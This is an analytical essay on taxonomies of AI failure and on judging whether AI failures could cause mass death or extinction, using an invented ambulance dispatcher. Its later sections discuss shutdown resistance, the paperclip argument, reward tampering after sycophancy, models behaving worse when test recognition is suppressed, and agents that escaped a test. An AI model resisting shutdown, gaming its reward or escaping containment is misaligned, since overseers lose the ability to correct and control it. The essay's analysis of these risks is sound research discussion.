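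- *Accidental steering*: several systems together push the world into a state that none of them anticipated.
- *Coordination failure*: systems with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: one system exploits the errors in another's model of the world.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: one system feeds another false evidence, or hides true evidence from it.
- *Goal co-option*: one system takes control of the computer, reward or output of another.

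Accidental steering is the easiest to miss in testing. In Manheim's simplest model, system $i$ shifts some quantity by $\alpha_i$, and further shifts do harm once the total passes $a$. The trouble starts when

$$\alpha_i<a\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i>a.$$

Suppose four ambulances stand near a moor that borders three cities, and callers on the moor are safe as long as two remain. Each city's dispatch software moves one ambulance into town. One or two of these moves would be harmless, but all three leave only one ambulance for the moor. Each program would have passed a test in a simulator where the other cities' ambulances stayed put. An investigator who examined the programs one by one after a death would find nothing wrong with any of them.

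Manheim's real cases are less serious. In one, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. He wrote in 2019 that such failures had caused little disruption so far, but he expected them to get worse as more capable systems came into contact. The list is mainly useful for reminding an examiner to check for other systems optimising in the same environment.

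### Sorting recorded incidents

The people who classify reports in the AI Incident Database can't inspect the systems involved, and usually have only news articles to work from. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a method designed for these conditions. An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which the articles nearly always reveal. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology the system probably used and what technical fault probably caused the harm. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the passages that support it.

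In a first trial, expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. On average, each incident received 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 causes of failure, so a scheme that allowed one cause per incident would have discarded most of the causes. Only 48.7% of all the labels were "known" rather than "potential". If the annotators were sure of every goal, about 61% of their labels for technologies and causes were "potential", so a chart of the most common causes of AI accidents based on these labels would consist largely of educated guesses.

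The method can also repeat its own errors. If early annotators wrongly blame bad sensors for driverless-car crashes, later annotators will find those labels when they look up similar incidents and may blame the sensors again. The written justifications help because later readers can check what the first guess was based on.

Pittaras and McGregor's early results don't include how often two annotators agreed. Figures on agreement are scarce in general, and a raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two examiners sort 100 deaths into those that perception caused and those that the objective caused. Each blames perception for 85 of them, and they agree on 80. That sounds respectable, but two people handing out labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 74.5 on average. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement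 expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.22,$$

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At least one examiner blamed the objective for 25 of the deaths, and both did so for only 5. The MIT AI Risk Repository's comparison of its language model with human experts needs the same care. If experts often disagree about causes, matching them is a modest achievement.

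The repository combines risks from many published lists and classifies them by cause and by subject. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release. It would label the dispatcher's failure "AI, unintentional, after release", the same as a robot with a cracked arm or a chatbot that gets a dose wrong. The classification by subject has seven areas. In the one for AI system failures, the annotator would have to choose between an AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and an AI that lacks capability or robustness, but neither describes a system that competently maximises the number its designers gave it.

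### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have procedures for identifying the hazards of a particular system, instead of relying on a general list.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. A radio that cuts out might score $9\times3\times2=54$. The team may not score the dispatcher's abandonment of rural patients at all, because no part has failed. If they do, it might score $10\times8\times9=720$ and rank first.

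The multiplication is crude because a fatal failure that is very rare and easy to detect scores $10\times1\times1=10$, less than a minor nuisance at $3\times4\times2=24$. The more serious limitation here is that the method starts from things that break, so it works well for examining the radios, screens and servers around a learned system, but not the system's objective.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including managers and regulators. They then ask how each control action could be dangerous, and what could bring that about. There are four ways to check, shown here for the dispatcher's order to send an ambulance:

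| How the action could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A distant patient gets no ambulance because the call can no longer score |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | A crew goes out in its fifteenth hour on duty |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order waits until every call that can still score has a crew |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A crew turns back because the system has downgraded the call |

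An analyst could fill in this table without knowing anything about machine learning, and would find dangers identified in earlier sections by studying rewards. The analyst then looks for causes, which may include a supervisor's screen that doesn't show who is still waiting. The weakness of STPA is that it requires a list of control actions. A dispatcher has only a few, but a chatbot can write any sentence, and an agent with access to a computer can run any command. For these systems the analyst has to use broad groups of actions, such as "gives medical advice", and may overlook a specific action that is dangerous.

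The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from road vehicles that have not malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 21448, a hazard can come from an insufficient specification, insufficient performance, or misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups.

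All three sources of hazard were present in Tempe: a design that didn't allow for people crossing between crosswalks, software that kept losing track of the woman, and an operator who wasn't watching. But the first version of ISO 21448 was published in 2019, the year after the crash, and it applies to cars rather than to dispatchers or chatbots.

### Three cases under four schemes

This table compares the Tempe crash, the pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low-risk, and the flattering GPT-4o update because the earlier analysis found different faults in them. The labels come from applying each scheme's definitions to the facts of the case.

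| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Siva Kumar and colleagues | *TASRA* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Distributional shift or safe exploration | Incomplete testing or distributional shift | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | Mistake |
| Asthma model | Wrong objective, but neither of its two problems; or distributional shift | Distributional shift | Worse than expected, if a hospital had used it | Misalignment or mistake |
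| GPT-4o update | Reward hacking or scalable oversight | Reward hacking | Worse than expected; the families allege something closer to wilful indifference | Misalignment |

Each label for the Tempe crash implies a different repair. If the fault was distributional shift, Uber had to teach its software about people who cross between crosswalks. If it was unsafe exploration, Uber should not have been learning on a public road with such weak safeguards. If it was wilful indifference, Uber had to replace managers, but that label requires evidence that they knew of the danger and didn't care. "Mistake" fits most of the approach, when the software predicted no collision, but fits poorly in the last second, when the software was holding back the brakes. That wasn't misalignment either, because Uber's engineers had written and approved the rule that held them back.

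The asthma model is hard to classify even within a single scheme. Its error lies in the objective, which puts it in Amodei and colleagues' first group. But the two problems in that group are side effects and reward hacking, and a model that only predicts deaths does neither. The model also fits distributional shift, since it learned from asthmatics in intensive care and a hospital would have applied it to asthmatics at home. A researcher who chose that label might try to make the model more robust, when the hospital needed an answer to a different question.

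Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, how to classify the asthma model's failure depends on what counts as part of the system. They give statistical bias as an example of misalignment and count unsuitable training data as an intrinsic reason. But they also warn that a medical system may make mistakes because doctors pass on important information by word of mouth and the records leave it out. If the records didn't show who had received intensive care, the model could not have predicted the factor that skewed its results, and the failure looks more like a mistake.

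The schemes come closest to agreeing about GPT-4o. Sycophancy is another of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment, and a story in *TASRA* describes an email assistant that earns approval by making its users anxious. Even here, classifying the failure as reward hacking suggests changing the reward, while classifying it as a scalable oversight problem suggests finding a practical way to learn how users are doing months later, though OpenAI could reasonably do both.

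A single death can also involve two faults in sequence. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models that had learned to flatter people for reward occasionally later tampered with the code that calculated their reward. The flattery was specification gaming, and its spread to a new situation was goal misgeneralisation. An examiner who could record only one category would leave out one of the two faults.

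### The objection that technical labels hide decisions

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied three of Amodei and colleagues' five problems, one from each group, to real cases. They conclude that the categories describe much of what happened but leave out the organisations around the machine.

Their examples of safe exploration are the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. In their view, both cars were in effect undergoing public testing and were expected to fail, so the important question is why nothing caught the failure, rather than why the software failed. The Tesla's software did not recognise a truck in its path. The driver could have overridden it at any moment, but he had come to rely on it and was not prepared to act.

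Their example of side effects is a lawsuit over viewing records that Netflix had released to improve its recommendations. The people in control had chosen to trade customers' privacy for accuracy. Their example of scalable oversight is an IBM system for advising on cancer treatment, on which a Texas hospital spent 62 million dollars over five years. The developers trained it on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept them from using patient records. When a breakthrough drug won approval on results from 55 patients, the system could not adjust its advice as doctors did. The system harmed no patients because no doctor trusted it enough to use it on them.

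The objection is persuasive in the case of the invented dispatcher. "Reward hacking" makes it sound as if the software alone caused the rural deaths. But people chose the 8-minute score and decided not to count very long waits, and perhaps an analyst noticed the problem and was told to drop it. A report that traces the deaths only as far as the objective leaves out the responsibility of all these people.

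The evidence is somewhat weaker than Raji and Dobbe make it sound. The NTSB listed Uber's failings only among the contributing factors in the Tempe crash, but they say it declared the company's inadequate safety culture the official cause. They also picked cases to match each heading and did not test reward hacking or distributional shift. Their study can show that technical headings leave things out, but not how often the missing part was the most important one.

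Blaming the organisation can also hide the technical fault. "Inadequate safety culture" would be a fair verdict on an ambulance service that ignored its rural patients, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that the score needs a penalty for every further minute of waiting. If new managers took safety more seriously but kept the old score, it would go on causing deaths.

### Which scheme suits which purpose

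For finding hazards before release, STPA is the best starting point for a system with a limited set of actions, because it covers people as well as software and can find hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The lists by Amodei and colleagues and by Manheim can help analysts spot hazards they may have missed, and FMEA can cover the hardware. A carmaker should work from ISO 21448 whichever of these methods it uses.

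An investigator should record several causes, each with its evidence and a degree of certainty, as Pittaras and McGregor's annotators do. For the dispatcher, the causes might be that the objective omits very long waits (known, from the design documents), that the supervisor's screen did not show waiting patients (known), and that managers had received a warning (potential, from one email). The investigator should also record whether a corrected objective or better perception would have prevented the death, because those answers stay useful even if researchers later rename all the categories.

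Research directors can use Amodei and colleagues' headings or DeepMind's three areas. A case may fit two categories, but it may then benefit from both lines of research. Shah and colleagues' division suits a developer deciding whether to guard against harmful use of a model or harmful behavior by the model itself.

Choosing a classification for rules is harder, because companies have a reason to prefer one label over another. If a law required them to report misalignment but not mistakes, Uber could have argued that the Tempe crash was a mistake, and on Shah and colleagues' definitions it would mostly have been right. A rule based on intent would be no easier to apply, because the evidence for wilful indifference is in the company's own files. A reporting duty should therefore depend on something an outsider can see, such as a death in which an automated system made or withheld a decision.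 Investigators with access to the logs can debate the cause afterwards. Aviation has long combined compulsory reports with published findings. AI had no such requirement in 2022, so Pittaras and McGregor were guessing at causes from news stories.

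## Judging whether a failure could kill many people

The invented dispatcher's policy of keeping every ambulance in the city causes 0.65 extra deaths per 100 life-threatening calls, or 65 a year in a service that takes 10,000 such calls. If 200 services of that size buy the software and it settles on the same policy in each, it will cause 13,000 extra deaths a year, even though it is no more capable than when one service used it.

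A faulty objective can therefore kill thousands of people through sales alone. To kill most people, or everyone, the errors would also have to affect systems that people can't live without, do harm too quickly for people to correct them or persist despite attempts to do so, and leave too few survivors to recover. People who warn about AI often combine these claims, but each one needs its own evidence.

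### Errors that coincide

Suppose each dispatch product has a 1% chance of containing the fault. If the 200 services each develop their own, there is an 87% chance that at least one has it, but practically no chance that half of them do. If they all buy the same product, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all do. Expected extra deaths are 130 a year either way, but sharing a product replaces a likely small loss with an unlikely, very large one. Sharing also makes the fault harder to notice, because a service with many rural deaths will look normal compared with its neighbours.

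Using several suppliers may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and some American emergency call centres on the same day. The failure did not involve a learned objective. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The episode shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt essential services in many countries at once, but it is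 not evidence that such a mistake kills many people.

A sudden failure may also kill fewer people than a hidden one. If for six hours the dispatcher gave every caller in all 200 services a very long wait, it would affect about 1,370 calls and cause about 106 extra deaths, and everybody would notice. The city policy causes that many extra deaths every three days, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Essential systems and speed

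An error in ambulance dispatch can harm few people apart from those who need an ambulance, while an error in the power supply could affect almost everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint about how AI failures might escalate, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics supply food and hospitals. They cite mathematical models by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in which networks that depend on each other fail more easily than the same networks would separately. Whether real power and telephone networks behave like this depends on how they are connected and which backups still work, and the models don't show that a cascade of failures could cause human extinction.

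Errors can spread faster than people can react. *TASRA* gives the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. According to American regulators, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, so a safeguard people had set up beforehand worked even though the crash was too fast for them to react.

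Deaths can't be reversed, unlike trades, which an exchange can cancel. But many of the ways a failure could kill people are much slower than a stock market. A program can misdirect every food shipment in a country within a second, but people won't starve for weeks, and in that time workers can load the lorries by hand.

### Why people might fail to stop it

One objection is that people can switch the system off. The computer scientist Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answers that a superintelligent machine would already have foreseen and prevented this, because it could not achieve its objective while off. He compares switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares". His claim holds only for a system whose skill extends to the people and machinery around the switch, which the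 comparison assumes without showing. Hardly anyone could beat AlphaGo at Go, but anyone in its server room could have unplugged it. The experiments described earlier found some resistance to shutdown and retraining in simulations, but no system that people were unable to stop.

People may also fail to stop a system that doesn't resist. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to turn off its software but no workable way to operate without it. If the 200 ambulance services had dismissed their human dispatchers, switching off the software could cause more deaths in the first week than leaving it on. Shutdown may also come too late to reverse the harm already done, or stop one copy while others keep running.

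*TASRA* describes an extreme case of dependence in a fictional story. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can run without human input. By the time it becomes clear that these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them for basic needs. In the best version of the ending, people shut the companies down and live through decades of hardship. The story is useful because no machine in it has to outwit anyone, but it assumes that governments fail at regulation for years while the damage becomes visible.

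### What extinction would take

A catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on electricity or global trade. Anyone who claims that a failure could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the people who would survive a collapse of modern services.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of a permanent loss as

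$$P(E)=P(C)\,(1-Q)+P(E\text{ without }C).$$

Here $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and $Q$ is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if $C$ happens. The last term covers gradual losses that don't involve a catastrophe. In an invented example, a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards give 0.1%, plus the last term. The event $E$ includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Billions of people could be alive after either of the last two, so a figure for "existential risk" is not the probability that everyone dies.

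### The paperclip argument

The best-known argument that a narrow objective could kill everyone comes from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into factories for them. The argument has six premises:

1. People could build a *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.
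2. It would be very powerful, and quite possibly nobody could stop it.
3. Its goal could be almost anything, however pointless.
4. A well-meaning team could give it such a goal by mistake.
5. It would resist any change to the goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips.
6. It could make the most paperclips by taking resources that people need to live.

The fourth premise has the most evidence. Earlier sections described many objectives that competent people got wrong, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem suggests that getting objectives right may become harder as capability grows.

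In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the third premise as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to overpower humanity, and general intelligence would include thinking about ethics, but the orthogonality thesis is about skill at reaching a given goal. Bostrom's article replies that a machine could understand morality perfectly well without being motivated by it. That does seem possible, but the thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't make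 any particular goal easy to instil.

The fifth premise applies only to a machine with a clearly identified top goal, a condition that people who retell the story often leave out. Bostrom stated this condition in 2003 and wrote that humans may not have such a goal. It isn't obvious that language models have one either, given how much their behaviour varies between attempts at the same task.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the sixth premise. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that only a mind shaped by natural selection would crave domination. Russell replies that a machine needn't crave it, because acquiring resources is a useful subgoal for almost any objective. Even a machine with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes a machine whose goal is to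 make exactly ten paperclips. It scores 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. After counting them, it may calculate a 99.9% chance that there are ten, which gives an expected score of 0.999. Another inspection could raise this to 0.9999, and stopping would add nothing, so the machine keeps building better instruments. The guide also mentions goals that give a machine less reason to do this, such as those with a short time horizon.

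The second premise matters most and has the least direct evidence. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies these risks, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a system as far above us as we are above ants could develop technologies we can hardly imagine, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. He may be right about such a system, but the comparison with ants doesn't show that anyone can build one, or how quickly it could turn ideas into factories and weapons.

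If the premises are read as claims about what could happen, they support the conclusion that the disaster could happen. *Superintelligence* makes the stronger claim that extinction is a "plausible default outcome" if machines improve themselves to superintelligence, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a summary of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Supporting that claim requires showing that each premise is likely, which the paperclip story can't do.

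### Taking the dispatcher through the barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest another way to test an extinction claim, which is to list the barriers that would have to fail. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. Their list has six barriers, and the dispatcher's record against them is mixed:

| Barrier | What an extinction claim has to show | What happens with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
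| Technical alignment | The system acts against its designers' intentions | Fails, because the score leaves out very long waits |
| Evaluation | Tests miss the danger, or managers ignore it | Fails, because the services check only the score |
| Containment | The system can reach enough of the world to do the harm | Mostly holds, because it can only direct ambulances |
| Governance | People in charge allow the system to run | Fails, because 200 services buy it |
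| Intervention | Nobody stops the harm in time | Holds once somebody counts the long waits |
| Preservation or recovery | Nobody survives, or the survivors can never rebuild | Holds, because almost everyone is unaffected |

Because the failure is contained, the number of deaths has an upper limit. The 200 services take a total of 2 million life-threatening calls a year. If every one of those callers waited very long, the assumed 10% risk of death would mean about 200,000 deaths a year. That would be a disaster, but it would kill a tiny fraction of humanity, and the yearly toll could not rise without more calls.

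A service that discovers the rural deaths can end the disaster, because the dispatcher does not model its supervisors and cannot obstruct them. The service can go back to its old rules the same day, provided it has kept people who know how to apply them. Human intervention would stop being a barrier only if the dispatcher had much wider abilities or society could no longer do without it, and more training on the same score would not bring about either condition.

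The barriers don't fail independently. If they did, six barriers that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail one time in a million. If one shared cause had a 1% chance of defeating all six, the figure would be at least 1%, or 10,000 times higher. In the ambulance services, evaluation and governance both fail because the testers and the buyers trust the same 8-minute score. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that some paths bypass a barrier. For example, a criminal can misuse a system that does exactly what its designers intended.

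The same test is useful for real incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past evaluation and containment, since they broke out of a test, but nobody was hurt. Anyone who cites the attack as a step towards extinction still has to explain how similar agents would get past the remaining barriers.

### Where the main positions disagree

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose what the systems end up pursuing. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time they're used on a system that could.

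In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that one that took commands too literally would fail in those settings. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure.

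Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a system's good behaviour when it has little power is evidence that it will behave well with a lot of power. Some of the experiments described earlier support Yudkowsky and Soares, because models behaved worse when researchers suppressed their signs of recognising a test. But early trials also caught a great deal of misconduct, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument also relies on companies insisting on such trials, which Uber did not do adequately before it put its test cars on public roads.

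Russell disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people can keep power from a highly capable system. They treat access to important decisions as something institutions grant, whereas he thinks a superintelligence would find ways to take it. He calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable" and wants developers to stop building systems that optimise a fixed objective. He is more hopeful about this remedy than Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that anyone knows how to build a safe replacement in time.

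The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes a different premise, that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, in its reply to the essay, titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. This disagreement matters for the barriers of governance and intervention because slow adoption gives institutions time to notice and repair failures. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the outcome they consider the median and give no probabilities, so a reader could also accept their forecast and still worry that there is, say, a 5% chance of disaster.

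The International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts wrote with backing from some 30 governments, relies more on what researchers have observed. Its February 2026 edition judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is. The report differs from Yudkowsky and Soares on whether present knowledge can settle what a superintelligence would do, and from Narayanan and Kapoor on how much weight to give an outcome that nobody can yet assign a reliable probability. The Hugging Face attack happened five months later, so the report's description of what agents could do was somewhat out of date by then.

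### What experts estimate

The best-known numerical estimates are three or four years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those invited replied. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and 80 experts on various risks. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

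| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| Another group from the same survey | Will human inability to control AI cause this? | 10% |
| Another group from the same survey | Will AI cause this within 100 years? | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |
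| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a change of wording doubled the median. The researchers' figures also include disempowerment, which may leave everyone alive, so they can't be compared directly with the tournament's.

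The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an estimate in steps, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He assigned a probability to each of six claims about the years up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. They run from whether people can build sufficiently capable systems to whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05.$$

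He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Lowering every factor by ten percentage points would make the product 1.6%, and raising every factor by ten points (or to 100% for the last) would make it about 13%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, so the steps are more useful for finding where people disagree than for calculating an answer.

None of these estimates can be checked against frequencies. Weather forecasters can count how often it rains on days when they gave a 10% chance of rain, but there is only one humanity, and nobody would be left to record the failure. Surviving so far also tells us very little about which estimate is right. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, a total risk of 10% implies a 99.6% chance of surviving the first three years, and a total risk of 0.38% implies a 99.99% chance.

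Forecasts of earlier steps are easier to check. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, which is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates, though it doesn't show how well the other barriers would hold.

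Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified danger in time, stop it once they have detected it, and restore services afterwards. The ambulance services could do this now by planting a fault in a simulated shift and timing how long supervisors take to notice who is still waiting, or by running a drill in which staff dispatch by hand for an hour. These tests would apply only to ambulance services, and good results would be weak evidence that people could recover from a disaster that also disabled the telephones, the hospitals and the neighbouring cities.
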